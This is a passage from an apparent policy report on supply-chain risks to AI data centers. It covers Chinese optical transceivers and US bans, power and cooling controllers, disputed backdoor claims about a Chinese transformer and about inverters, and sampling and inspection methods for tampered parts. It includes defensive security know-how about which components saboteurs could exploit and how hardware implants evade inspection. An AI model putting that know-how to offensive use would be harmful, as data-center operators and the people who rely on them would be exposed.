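| Revenue in 2025, transceivers for data communication | About 60% | Counterpoint, in 권 |
| Market share or manufacturing capacity | 56% | Martindale |
| Revenue in early 2026, data communication components, three Chinese suppliers only | 51% | Cignal AI |
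| Units shipped, 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules | Over 70% | 华尔街见闻 |

The last row is the most relevant to new AI data centers, which use the fastest modules, but the origin of its figure is the least explained. All of these figures are based on the nationality of the company, which can differ from the place of manufacture. Innolight, the largest maker, has been expanding its factories in Thailand and Malaysia since 2024, and 华尔街见闻 reports that by 2025 its plants outside China could meet American demand on their own.

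Estimates of Innolight's own market share also vary. Counterpoint Research estimates that it earns about 27% of data center transceiver revenue, ahead of the American company Coherent at about 17%. Cignal AI puts Innolight at 34% of data communication component revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 25% a year earlier. Innolight's rapid growth may explain some of the gap.

### The FCC's plan and the transceiver bill

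American officials were worried about these companies before the FCC became involved. In October 2025, Deputy Secretary of War Stephen Feinberg recommended adding Innolight and its Chinese rival Eoptolink to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026). The Pentagon added Innolight in June 2026.

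On August 4, 2026, Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models to stop Chinese companies from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting American data centers. Officials hoped to put the ban into effect before the end of the year, though Reuters' sources warned that officials could still change or drop it. The FCC already had a procedure ready because it had recently acted against new models of foreign-made drones and routers.

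In September, several news outlets reported that Chinese optical transceivers had avoided restrictions from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Lee and Cheng (2026), in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs as NPO, CPO battle*, connected this to an update of the FCC's equipment rules. The update bars the FCC from authorizing devices that contain certain digital components from companies on its Covered List, which names suppliers and equipment that the government considers a security risk. The leading Chinese transceiver makers are not on the list.

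The FCC adopted the rule on July 22, almost two weeks before Reuters reported the separate import ban, although the rule was not officially published until September. Its publication is therefore not evidence that the FCC had dropped the ban.

The rule could also apply to transceivers later. It covers any part that uses digital circuits running above 9,000 cycles per second, which includes practically every modern transceiver. If Innolight's communications equipment were added to the Covered List, the FCC would have to refuse new devices containing Innolight's digital parts. However, the FCC can't add a company on its own. It needs a finding from one of the sources named in the law, and the Pentagon's list of military companies is separate from the Covered List. The FCC also declined to ban components from every company controlled by a foreign adversary, but left the question open.

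On September 25, Republican senators John Cornyn and Dave McCormick and Democratic senators John Fetterman and Ruben Gallego introduced a bill to keep Innolight and Eoptolink transceivers out of sensitive federal systems. The bill would extend an existing restriction on government purchases of semiconductors. The sponsors' main technical reason is that advanced transceivers can contain reprogrammable firmware, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *McCormick, Fetterman cosponsor bill to prevent Chinese-made optical transceivers from being used* (2026). The government would have five years to comply and could grant waivers. The secretaries of commerce and defense could add more companies to the restriction. Private AI companies could still buy the transceivers for their commercial data centers.

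In November, AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that Microsoft and other companies had lobbied against the import ban. Several of them had met officials from the National Security Council and the White House science office weeks after the August report. Microsoft had 35 American data centers under construction and 134 more planned.

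According to the same story, the government was considering a compromise that would ban only Chinese transceivers able to carry 3.2 terabits per second, four times the speed of an 800-gigabit module. Morgan Stanley expects manufacturers to increase production of 3.2-terabit transceivers in 2028 and data centers to install them widely in 2029. As of November 11, the FCC had not publicly addressed the plan.

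The threshold is a reasonable way to give American manufacturers time, but a weak security measure. A malicious 800-gigabit module could interrupt a training run just as well as a faster one, and sites now under construction could keep their Chinese modules for years.

### The case for a ban and the case against

The House Select Committee on China wants the FCC to go ahead, arguing that a company on the Pentagon's list "should not be wiring America's data centres." The committee's argument is based on who controls the supplier, so it doesn't require evidence that anyone has found a malicious module. Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so Innolight might be unable to refuse an order to alter its firmware. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies also thinks that transceivers "definitely pose a risk," according to Tom's Hardware's *US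 mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech*.

John Miller, general counsel of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a technology lobbying group, warned that a ban could nearly halt data center construction and leave accelerators idle for lack of transceivers to connect them. ITI has a stake in the matter because its members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which buy transceivers in huge numbers. But independent analysts also doubt that other suppliers could fill the gap. Neil Shah, an analyst quoted in Counterpoint Research's *Hidden China risks are emerging in America’s multibillion-dollar AI data center boom* (2026), said that Coherent and Lumentum, the main American competitors, could not absorb Innolight's and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months. Cignal AI also said they could not do so "anytime soon."

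These estimates are for a complete loss of Chinese supply, but the reported ban would cover only new models. The FCC's recent component rule lets companies keep importing and using equipment the agency has already authorized. If the transceiver ban worked the same way, the harm would build gradually as data centers moved to faster modules. Miller's warning seems exaggerated for the ban as reported, and much too strong for the 3.2-terabit version.

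ITI's requests to the FCC are also in tension. In its August filing, ITI asked the agency to focus on companies and products with clear links to foreign adversaries rather than list all foreign-made transceivers, according to the Chinese outlet 金融界's *FCC扰动再迎积极信号！光模块“一刀切”纳入限制清单概率进一步降低* (2026). A ban on Innolight alone would arguably meet that standard, given the Pentagon's finding, but ITI asked the FCC to leave transceivers off the list altogether.

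China's embassy in Washington accused the US of "overstretching the concept of national security," and Beijing has said that it will respond if necessary. It could do so by restricting exports of indium phosphide, a semiconductor material used in many of the lasers and light sensors in fast transceivers. China is a major supplier of the material and has required export licenses for it since February 2025. Tighter restrictions could slow American and Japanese manufacturers just as they try to replace Chinese modules.

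China and the United States both have a lot to lose from a complete break. Cignal AI estimates that large American cloud companies account for more than 60% of Innolight's business, which would be over $1.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Chinese module makers also still need American DSPs. Even so, an open cutoff is easier for China than a hidden sabotage program, which requires altered firmware and a trigger. Operators can prepare for a cutoff by keeping spares and signing contracts with suppliers outside China, which would also help after sabotage.

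### Limits of any ban

A ban on modules made in China would miss those that Innolight makes in Thailand. A ban on modules from Chinese companies would cover these, but it would miss Chinese parts inside other companies' modules, which Schuman notes are common. Buyers would need to know who made the controller and its firmware, as well as the module's brand.

A rule written for removable modules may also become outdated. Manufacturers are starting to move the optical parts onto the switch's circuit board, next to its main chip (near-packaged optics), or into the same package as the chip (co-packaged optics). This saves power, but if a part inside a chip package is faulty or suspicious, the operator might have to replace much more than a small module. Chinese companies may keep a large role in near-packaged optics. In April 2026, Google ordered 12 million of these units, all from Innolight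 and Eoptolink, according to 华尔街见闻.

Operators can reduce the risk of an outage without waiting for the FCC. They can block firmware updates to transceivers except during planned maintenance and split each layer of the network between two manufacturers whose modules run different firmware. If every module from one manufacturer then failed at once, about half the links would survive, and training could continue slowly while technicians replaced the failed modules. Using two brands that share a controller and its firmware would offer much less protection.

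## Power and cooling equipment

Some of a site's power and cooling equipment is little more than metal and oil, while other equipment contains small computers that connect to a network. A remote attacker cannot hack equipment that has no computer, so a cheap pump controller can be a bigger security problem than a 200-ton transformer.

### How power reaches the chips and heat leaves them

A large AI site often takes power from the grid at more than 100,000 volts. The power reaches the accelerators in four steps:

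1. A main transformer lowers the voltage to a few tens of thousands of volts, and smaller transformers near the data halls lower it to several hundred.
2. Switchgear (cabinets of heavy switches and circuit breakers) routes the power and cuts off any section with a fault. Small computers called protective relays decide when to open the breakers.
3. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) covers gaps with its batteries. Batteries provide direct current, which an inverter turns into the alternating current that the building uses.
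4. Power supplies in each rack turn this back into direct current, and converters on the server boards lower it to the roughly one volt that a chip needs.

If the grid fails, generators feed the switchgear in place of the main transformer.

At a liquid-cooled site, coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and carries their heat to a coolant distribution unit. This unit contains the pumps and passes the heat to a second loop of water. The second loop runs to chillers, fans or cooling towers, which release the heat outdoors.

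The table gives rough estimates of how soon computation stops on the affected machines if a unit fails at full load and no duplicate takes over.

| Equipment | Controller or network connection | Time until computation stops |
|---|---|---|
| Main transformer | Often a monitoring unit and a voltage controller | Minutes if the generators don't start; otherwise it continues |
| Switchgear after the UPS | Protective relays, usually networked | Under a second |
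| UPS | Controller and network card | Under a second, unless power can bypass it |
| Generator | Engine controller, usually networked | Minutes, but only during a grid failure |
| Rack power supply | Small controller that reports to the operator | 10 to 20 milliseconds |
| Coolant distribution unit | Pump controller, usually networked | Under a minute |
| Chiller | Controller linked to the building-management system | Several minutes |

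How fast the coolant warms after a failure depends on how much water is available to absorb the heat. If the pumps stop, the coolant in a rack that draws 130 kilowatts and holds 20 liters warms by about 1.5°C every second. The accelerators soon slow down and then shut down, which usually prevents damage. If only the chillers fail, the pumps keep spreading the heat through the whole second loop. If that loop holds 10,000 liters per megawatt, its water takes about seven minutes to warm by 10°C.

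Duplicate equipment can prevent most of these stoppages. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes a fully fault-tolerant site as one that duplicates everything, including the AI hardware. Few companies would buy twice as many accelerators for a training run that can restart from a saved copy, so a training site is more likely to duplicate only its pumps and parts of its power system.

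### What an attacker could use

A bare transformer consists of copper windings around a steel core, usually in a tank of oil. It has no software or data connection. A dishonest manufacturer could weaken the insulation so that the transformer fails early, but could not choose the day it fails. The current through the transformer varies with the site's workload, but a spy could measure the same variation on a power line without tampering with the transformer.

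However, large transformers usually come with electronics. Sensors give early warning of faults by tracking the temperature of the oil and the gases dissolved in it. Many transformers also have a tap changer, a switch that adjusts the output voltage. An attacker who controlled the sensors could hide a developing fault, and one who controlled the tap changer could push the voltage out of range until a protective relay disconnected the transformer.

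Inverters are more useful to a saboteur because software controls their output directly. A data center has them in its UPS units and in any large batteries that smooth swings in a training job's power demand. Manufacturers often build in remote access for updates, so a single compromised update could affect many units at once.

A building-management system monitors and controls equipment across the whole site. A spy could use it to learn the layout and see when large computing jobs start and stop, and a saboteur could use it to turn off the cooling. The American Security Project warns that cooling controllers, building-management systems and fire suppression controls come from a small set of vendors with opaque supply chains. It also reports that American companies have begun to buy liquid-cooling technology from two Chinese firms, Lingyi iTech and Feilong Auto Components. The risk depends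 on which parts these firms supply, since a metal cooling plate can leak but can't be hacked.

In November 2023, hackers from Iran's Revolutionary Guard broke into programmable logic controllers at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced the system into manual operation. US authorities blamed weak passwords and controllers exposed to the internet. Like the other best-documented attacks on this kind of equipment, this one did not involve hidden electronics. The case also matters to data centers with cooling towers because the largest can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, often from small utilities with few IT staff.

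The American Security Project warns that hackers who control how a site schedules its computing jobs could make its power demand jump or drop by more than 100 megawatts, which could trigger failures on the surrounding grid. Such an attack may not require touching the power equipment.

### The Chinese transformer taken to Sandia

Gladstone's *America's Superintelligence Project* makes the strongest public claim about hidden electronics in power equipment, that back-door electronics "are known to have been installed in Chinese-made transformers." It links to CBN News' *A Cyber Pearl Harbor*, where the only source for the claim is Joe Weiss, an engineer and independent consultant. He says the US government found such electronics in one Chinese transformer and then intercepted the next one to arrive. The story includes no document, photograph or technical description of the find.

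The US government did intercept the transformer. Vice's *The Mysterious Case of the Missing 250-Ton Chinese Power Transformer* reports that the Western Area Power Administration (WAPA), a utility within the US Department of Energy, ordered it in 2017 from the Chinese company JiangSu HuaPeng for nearly $3 million, to use at a substation in Colorado. The manufacturer shipped it to Houston in August 2019. WAPA then canceled the company's plans to install it and took it to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. The public learned of this only in May 2020, shortly after President Trump signed an order restricting foreign grid equipment.

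The government has never published what Sandia found. WAPA's chief executive told Vice that the information was protected, and the manufacturer denied that its equipment contained a backdoor. Robert M. Lee, who heads the industrial security company Dragos and advised the Department of Energy, reviewed the backdoor claim with colleagues from SANS. They gave it a credibility score of zero because the person making it had no evidence and was in no position to know firsthand.

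A year later, in a July 2021 interview, a better-placed witness said the laboratory had found added hardware in the transformer. He was Latham Saddler, a former director of intelligence programs at the National Security Council. According to the advocacy site Secure the Grid, Saddler said the hardware gave somebody in China the ability to act on the transformer. Industrial Cyber's *Chinese transformers in critical electric sector confirmed by two US administrations* counts his account as confirmation, but he had already left the government and no official has backed him up.

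His account also differs from the earlier one. Control Global's *Do the Chinese “own” our electric grids and other infrastructures?* places the backdoor in a transformer that WAPA had already installed, while Saddler described the one at Sandia. Both accounts could be true, but they don't corroborate each other.

The manufacturer's North American representative said that the transformer's electronic accessories came from American and British companies, according to E&E News' *Trump's grid order blindsides electricity sector*. If Sandia did find something, someone could have added it in China, or it could have been inside a Western part.

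The episode shows that the Department of Energy was worried enough to give up a $3 million transformer and order another. Saddler's statement makes it reasonable to suspect that Sandia found something, but Gladstone's word "known" is too strong for the public evidence.

### Radios in inverters and batteries

The evidence about inverters is somewhat better. On May 14, 2025, Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters. The full story, carried by TechCentral, relies on two anonymous sources. One said experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months. Neither source would name the manufacturers or say how many devices had been found, and Reuters could not establish how many products the experts had examined.

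In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) dismissed the story as "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for more details and credible named sources. But the Department of Energy did not deny the findings when Reuters asked. It said that manufacturers often fail to document what their products can do, and that such functions "may not have malicious intent." An innocent explanation is possible. For example, a company might use the same circuit board in several products and leave in a radio that only some of them need.

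The story therefore supports the claim that some products had undisclosed ways to communicate, but not that anyone intended to use them for sabotage. DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026) found no known case of Chinese inverters shutting down part of a European grid. Remote shutoff is also a normal feature of inverters from any manufacturer.

Governments have acted against foreign inverters anyway. In May 2026, the European Commission confirmed that it would stop EU money from paying for Chinese inverters, though existing ones can stay in use. In July, the FCC banned foreign-produced inverters, listing them as a national security threat (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *US government bans foreign-produced inverters*). A month later, it extended the ban to wired inverters and exempted some that qualify for an American manufacturing tax credit (Touriño Jacobo, 2026,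 *FCC removes eligible 45X inverters from foreign ban, includes wired ones*).

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (July 2025) warns that dependence on imports exposes AI developers to sudden supply cutoffs and to cyberattacks, "with 'backdoors' periodically identified in energy components produced in China." Its only source for the backdoors is the Reuters story, which described unexplained radios, not proven backdoors. Because that was a single report, "periodically" is also hard to justify. The Daily Beast later stretched the remark, which was only about energy components, to cover Chinese products in the AI supply chain generally.

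### The transformers at xAI's Colossus site

The clearest public example of an AI company using Chinese power equipment is xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee. Oligarch Watch's *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* used customs records to show that an xAI affiliate had imported at least eight shipments of Chinese transformers since October 2024, totaling 2,218 metric tons. Some could carry more than 10,000 kilovolt-amps (kVA), roughly enough for 10 megawatts of equipment, and the rest between 650 and 10,000 kVA. xAI also bought transformers from the South Korean company Hyosung HICO and publicized that purchase.

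The shipments came in 1,069 packages averaging about two metric tons each. A 10,000-kVA transformer weighs perhaps ten times as much, so many of the packages probably held radiators and other parts. If transformers of this type weigh about 2 metric tons per 1,000 kVA, the imported transformers could handle around 1,100 megawatts in total. The first Colossus data center uses about 300 megawatts, so the imports would have been more than enough for the whole building even if all its power passed through two Chinese transformers in a row. The records don't show where xAI installed the transformers.

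xAI told The Daily Beast only that "Legacy Media Lies," which does not address the customs records. But the records establish the origin of the transformers, not that anyone tampered with them. They also leave out what matters most for sabotage, namely who made the monitoring electronics and whether these connect to a network. If the transformers have no such electronics, xAI's main exposure is that it might have trouble getting replacements from China during a crisis.

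### The August 2026 order on grid equipment

The White House's executive order *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) could affect purchases like xAI's. It allows the Department of Energy to block deals for foreign-made grid equipment if a company controlled by a designated country supplied the equipment, its software or a critical component. Norman (2026), in *Trump bans foreign power equipment over national security risks*, counts 24 such countries, including China, and notes that the order doesn't block any deals until the department makes a determination. The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) says the implementing rules are due around December 24, 2026.

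It is unclear how much of a data center the order covers. Its equipment list includes transformers, backup generators, industrial controllers and UPS units that support critical infrastructure. However, the order applies to the high-voltage grid, including lines of 69,000 volts or more, and excludes local distribution. It might cover a site's main substation but probably not the small transformers beside the data halls. The department could also require owners to isolate or replace existing equipment, but it would first have to consider whether secure replacements are available.

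*Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026) reports that industry representatives support the order's aim but think it should restrict equipment by function and capability rather than geography. They are right about sabotage, since a networked controller is a greater risk than a steel tank from the same country. But geography matters for supply, because a government can stop exports of steel tanks as easily as exports of controllers.

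Texas has a narrower law that focuses on remote access to equipment rather than any use of it, according to Morgan Lewis' *Bulk-Power System Executive Order Adds a New Grid Supply Chain Compliance Layer* (2026). This addresses the most plausible route of attack without forcing owners to replace passive parts, but it does not address a supply cutoff.

### Lead times and the cost of one failure

Anthropic estimated in July 2025 that American manufacturers needed about three years to deliver transformers and circuit breakers. Other equipment usually arrives sooner. A large diesel generator takes roughly one to two years, and a chiller or coolant distribution unit takes roughly six months to a year. These waits vary widely by manufacturer and size, and the August order could lengthen them if it removes Chinese suppliers from the market.

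To see what a spare is worth, suppose a site uses 300 megawatts and has 200,000 accelerators. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) describes the first Colossus data center as close to this size. Assume that an accelerator-hour is worth $2 and that four main transformers share the load with no reserve capacity.

| Failed unit | Accelerators affected | Loss without a spare | Loss with a spare on site |
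|---|---|---|---|
| Main transformer (75 MW) | 50,000 | $440 million in six months, $2.6 billion in three years | $50 million (three weeks to install) |
| Coolant distribution unit (1 MW) | About 670 | $6 million in six months | $32,000 (one day to install) |
| Generator (3 MW) | 2,000, during grid failures only | $4,000 per hour of grid failure | None, if already connected |

The three-year figure is an upper limit. Long before then, the operator would find a used transformer, run the other three slightly above their normal rating, or move the accelerators to another site. Six months is more realistic, and it matches the low end of the recovery estimate that a site's security lead gave Gladstone.

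Even so, a spare transformer is well worth buying. If each of the four transformers has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, a spare saves an average of about $15 million a year. At a price of $5 million, it would pay for itself in about four months, even if no one ever attacked the site. A fifth transformer that is already connected would be better still, because it could take over within minutes instead of weeks.

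Most large transformers are custom-built, so buyers usually need to order spare transformers along with the originals. Custom designs also limit Anthropic's proposal for a national reserve of grid equipment, which would work best if data centers agreed on a few standard designs. Spares are safer stored away from the working transformers, because a saboteur could destroy both if they were side by side.

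### Keeping attackers out of the controllers

Like BMCs, power and cooling controllers are safer on a separate network. Staff outside that network still need to see temperatures and alarms, but a one-way link can send these out without letting commands in. An undocumented cellular radio would bypass these protections because it doesn't use the operator's network. If the Reuters story is accurate, operators need to both check inverters and batteries for hidden radios and secure the cables between them.

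Removing remote access for vendors closes another common route for attackers. In 2013, criminals broke into the network of the American retailer Target with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. The contractor's account was for billing and project management, so even access that has nothing to do with the machinery can be dangerous. Without remote access, the vendor has to send a technician, which slows repairs. A reasonable compromise is to open a connection for a single job, watch what the vendor does, and close the connection afterward.

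Some protection should not depend on software. A mechanical relief valve will still release excess pressure when a hacked controller shows normal readings, and a simple temperature switch can start a backup pump without relying on the controller.

Operators can also split their orders between suppliers, as with transceivers, provided the controllers and inverters run different firmware. For bare transformers, the main benefit is a second source of replacements. But parts from different manufacturers often aren't interchangeable, so a site with two kinds of pump may need two sets of spares.

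## Checking components before they are installed

A suspect part is easier to catch at delivery than after it is running among hundreds of thousands of others, but only if the operator has already decided which parts to check, knows who made them, and has a trustworthy reference to compare them with. A supply-chain security plan organizes this work, from the first order to the part's disposal.

For most details, the SL5 draft refers readers to a NIST guide, SP 800-161, *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022). NIST wrote it for federal agencies, and private companies can follow it voluntarily. In June 2026, NIST replaced its 2006 guide to writing security plans with *Developing Security, Privacy, and Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Plans for Systems* (Licata, McWhite and colleagues, 2026), which treats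 the supply-chain plan as a companion to the security and privacy plans.

### The plan in order

1. List the critical parts. The operator works out what the site would lose if each part failed or came under an attacker's control. NIST's guide asks for inspection and counterfeit scanning of critical parts "at a minimum," so a part that is missing from the list may get no checks at all.
2. Trace the suppliers. The guide's inventory covers only direct suppliers, but it also advises buyers to research fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. For a transceiver, the direct supplier might be a switch company, while the firmware comes from a contractor three steps further back.
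3. Write the contract. It should give the buyer the right to inspect, require suppliers to pass on news of security problems, and oblige them to put the same terms in their subcontracts.
4. Protect the shipment. The buyer can switch carriers and routes at random, or have goods delivered to a depot that conceals who ordered them.
5. Inspect on arrival, and again from time to time, since someone could also tamper with a part after installation.
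6. Record each part's serial number, firmware version and location. If the manufacturer later reports a bad batch, the operator can find the affected units in minutes. The same records help investigators trace parts after a sale.
7. Control repair and disposal. A part that comes back from a repair shop needs the same inspection as a new one. Old BMCs and switches may still hold passwords and network settings, so the operator should erase or destroy their memory.

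The third step depends on the buyer's bargaining power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that buyers have less leverage because few companies make the main hardware for AI training. A company ordering 600,000 transceivers can probably insist on inspection rights, but one ordering a few hundred servers has little hope of getting new terms from the server maker, let alone from ASPEED, with which it has no contract.

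The fourth step addresses a documented threat. Files leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 described how the US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted Cisco network equipment, installed implants and sent the boxes on to their buyers. Cisco later said it shipped some sensitive orders to addresses with no connection to the customer. Boyens and colleagues recommend similar methods, and add that buyers can send the paperwork separately from the goods. These methods hide the buyer from someone watching shipments in transit, but not from anyone at the factory who knows about the order. They also work less well for heavy equipment, since a 200-ton transformer on a special railcar is hard to disguise.

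Buying only from approved manufacturers and distributors is another cheap protection. In 2012, the US Government Accountability Office reported that it had bought 16 supposedly military-grade electronic parts through online marketplaces, and that none was genuine. The result isn't typical of ordinary purchases, because the investigators asked for rare, obsolete and even nonexistent parts. But an operator who urgently needs a discontinued spare may face a similar risk.

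### What the SL5 draft tests

The SL5 draft describes one acceptance test in detail. The buyer takes a sample of accelerators and checks that the server can't read their protected memory, that their attestation proofs are valid, and that they reject unsigned firmware. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify how large the sample should be. The test also checks only these security features, so a chip with a hidden extra circuit could pass.

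The draft sets no comparable test for secondary components, but it reproduces a useful NIST list of warning signs that call for an inspection, including a change in a part's packaging, specifications, factory or seller. The table lists some checks the author suggests for the five components ranked earlier.

| Component | Check on arrival | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | Read the firmware directly from its flash chip, and confirm that the BMC rejects an unsigned update | A weakness in the vendor's official firmware |
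| Optical transceiver | Compare the controller firmware across batches, and confirm that the host can block updates | A hidden trigger in firmware that every batch shares |
| HBM | Run the accelerator's own memory tests | Most deliberate changes inside the stack |
| Transformer | Repeat the factory's electrical tests, and inspect the monitoring unit separately | Insulation that was already weak at the factory |
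| Coolant pump | Search its controller for radios, and compare the firmware with the vendor's copy | A radio that stays off during the search |

### How many units to test

Suppose a site receives 100,000 network cards and an attacker has altered 1% of them. A card picked at random has a 99% chance of being clean, so the chance that 300 cards are all clean is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Testing 300 cards therefore finds at least one altered card about 95% of the time.

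If the attacker has altered only five cards, the same sample is very unlikely to catch any of them. Each has a 0.3% chance of being among the 300, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.997⁵, or about 1.5%.

| Altered cards in 100,000 | Chance that 300 tests find one | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | About 300 |
| 100 | 26% | About 2,950 |
| 5 | 1.5% | About 45,000 |
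| 1 | 0.3% | 95,000 |

At one hour per card, 45,000 tests would take one technician more than 20 working years. The table also assumes that the test never misses an altered card. If it catches one only half the time, 300 tests have a 78% chance of finding the 1% attack, and the operator needs about 600 tests for a 95% chance. Even a test that wrongly flags only one clean card in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms, and at most five real ones, if the operator tested the whole delivery.

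Whether sampling is enough depends on what the attacker wants. A saboteur who hopes to stop a large site by disabling its transceivers has to alter thousands of them, so even a small sample would probably include one. A spy may need only one BMC on the management network. If the spy also knows which of 100,000 boxes is going to a sensitive machine, they can alter only that box, and a small sample would probably miss it.

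Operators can reduce this advantage by deciding at random, after delivery, where each unit goes. Suppose that 20 of the 100,000 cards will go into the site's most sensitive machines. The chance that any of the five altered cards goes into one of them is about 0.1%. The operator can also test all 20 cards thoroughly, which is less work than testing 300. Random assignment works for interchangeable parts that a site buys in bulk, but not for a custom part with only one possible use.

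Sampling every shipment also helps, because an attacker who intercepts a truck may alter a whole pallet at once. If the cards arrive on 500 pallets of 200, testing one card from each pallet always includes a card from the altered pallet. Picking 500 cards at random from the whole delivery would miss that pallet more than a third of the time.

### What each inspection can find

| Method | What it can find | What it can't find |
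|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Added chips, fresh solder, altered labels | Anything under a chip or inside the board |
| X-ray | Hidden chips and wires, an extra chip inside a package | Altered firmware, small changes to a chip's circuits |
| Electrical measurement | Additions that change how the board draws power or carries signals | Dormant circuits whose effect is smaller than normal variation |
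| Firmware comparison | Changes to stored code | Changes to hardware, code in memory that the operator can't read |
| Microscope imaging of the bare chip | Changes to the circuits themselves | Altered firmware, tampering with any other unit |

Malicious chips can be hard to spot by visual inspection. In 2019, the security researcher Monta Elkins used less than $200 worth of tools to add a chip about 5 millimeters wide to the circuit board of a Cisco firewall. The chip could give an attacker control of the firewall's settings. An inspector without a clean board for comparison could easily mistake such a chip for an ordinary part.

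X-rays show parts that a camera can't see, but an X-ray of a crowded server board is hard to interpret without a reference image. Electrical tests also rely on a reference. For a transformer, engineers can measure how the windings respond to a range of frequencies at the factory and repeat the measurement on arrival. A different response suggests that something inside moved or changed on the way. The method can't reveal a weakness that was present at both measurements.

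Firmware comparison is the only one of these methods that operators can easily apply to every unit. Devices that support attestation can report their firmware automatically. For the rest, a technician should read the memory chip directly, because altered firmware can misreport its version. The technician has to ignore stored settings and serial numbers, which legitimately differ from unit to unit.

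Microscope imaging has the best measured results. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Endres Puschner and colleagues (2023) photographed four chips with an electron microscope, compared the images with design files that contained 40 small discrepancies, and found 37 of them. The three they missed were all in the chip with the smallest features (28 nanometers). The method also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million circuit elements.

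These results are impressive, but the method destroys the chip and requires the manufacturer's complete design. The newest accelerators also have much smaller features than the four chips. The method is more promising for BMCs and other secondary components, which often use older manufacturing processes. Comparable figures for X-ray or electrical inspection of AI server boards are hard to find, so buyers have reason to be wary of vendors who promise a particular detection rate.

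Ordinary performance tests are not enough, because a sabotaged chip can pass them. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues described a way to weaken a chip's random-number generator without adding any transistors or wires. The altered design still passed its built-in tests. A year later, other researchers showed that an electron microscope could reveal this kind of change, but few buyers would think to look for it.

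Every comparison in the table also needs a trustworthy reference. If the factory altered the whole production run, comparing two units from the same delivery won't reveal the alteration. A buyer can get a better reference by ordering a few units anonymously from another distributor, or by asking the manufacturer for its design files. Neither helps if the manufacturer put the alteration into the official design.

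### Designs that trust parts less

Inspection will miss some tampered parts, so an alternative is to build a site that stays secure even when a few parts are malicious. RAND's plan for secure inference data centers divides the facility into partitions so that a compromised part can't freely reach the rest. Some links between partitions are data diodes, which have a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no firmware update can make them carry data backward.

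Inference needs traffic in both directions because users send questions and receive answers. A diode on the incoming link stops weights from leaving that way, but the outgoing link has to let answers through. RAND would use formal methods on the outgoing link to prove mathematically that the system follows its specification. For example, if the specification allows only short messages in a fixed format, it would be much harder for a malicious server to send out a file of weights.

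RAND also wants hardware with only the features the facility needs. A part with fewer features has fewer flaws to exploit and is easier to inspect. But purpose-built parts come in small batches, so an attacker who learns of the order knows where the parts are going, and random placement then offers little protection.

RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use, because it depends on fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so operators can't yet judge how well the complete system would work. The design is also better at keeping secrets than at keeping the site running; a data diode, for example, doesn't protect against a sabotaged pump.

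The SL5 draft applies the same idea to parts of the network. Data leaving for another building must pass through two encryptors in series, made by different manufacturers, so a spy would have to defeat both. The draft also calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. It doesn't specify the limit, but at 100 kilobits per second, one terabyte would take about two and a half years to transfer. Such limits protect weights much better than encryption keys, which are far smaller.

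*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a similar check on the computations themselves. The system would record the work and repeat a random sample of it on several kinds of trusted hardware. If a tampered accelerator returned wrong answers, they would not match the results from the trusted hardware. This could catch sabotage that X-rays miss, but not a part that computes correctly while leaking data.

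### Standards and the NSA's guidance

Published standards don't yet fully cover checks on components before installation. NIST's draft on AI data centers, SP 800-239, warns that state attackers target servers and network equipment, and that rapidly growing demand has left the hardware supply chain concentrated and poorly secured. But the remedies Guo and Tomlinson propose are mostly for equipment already running.

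A second effort would draw on the NSA's knowledge of how states attack hardware. In June 2025, two Republicans and two Democrats in the U.S. House introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), which would have the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook" identifying weaknesses in advanced AI data centers and in the critical components of AI technology. However, the bill concerns theft, so it would not require advice on protecting a transformer or pump from sabotage.

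Congress then passed a similar but broader requirement in its annual defense act, which became law on December 18, 2025. These annual acts have been the usual route for federal AI laws since 2022, according to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")*, an entry in a database of AI laws, says the NSA must publish and update guidance against theft and sabotage by other countries. Carahsoft's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY26*, a summary by a company that sells technology to the government, adds supply-chain risks to what the guidance must cover.

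The NSA can issue the guidance in classified or unclassified form. Classified guidance could describe real attacks in more detail, but many component makers and smaller data center companies could not read it. The best outcome for secondary components would be a public list of tests, with the reasons for them in a classified annex.

The same act directs the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI systems it buys, with requirements that weigh costs against benefits (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*). The framework could affect commercial sites if suppliers make one version of a product for all their customers.

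### Import rules

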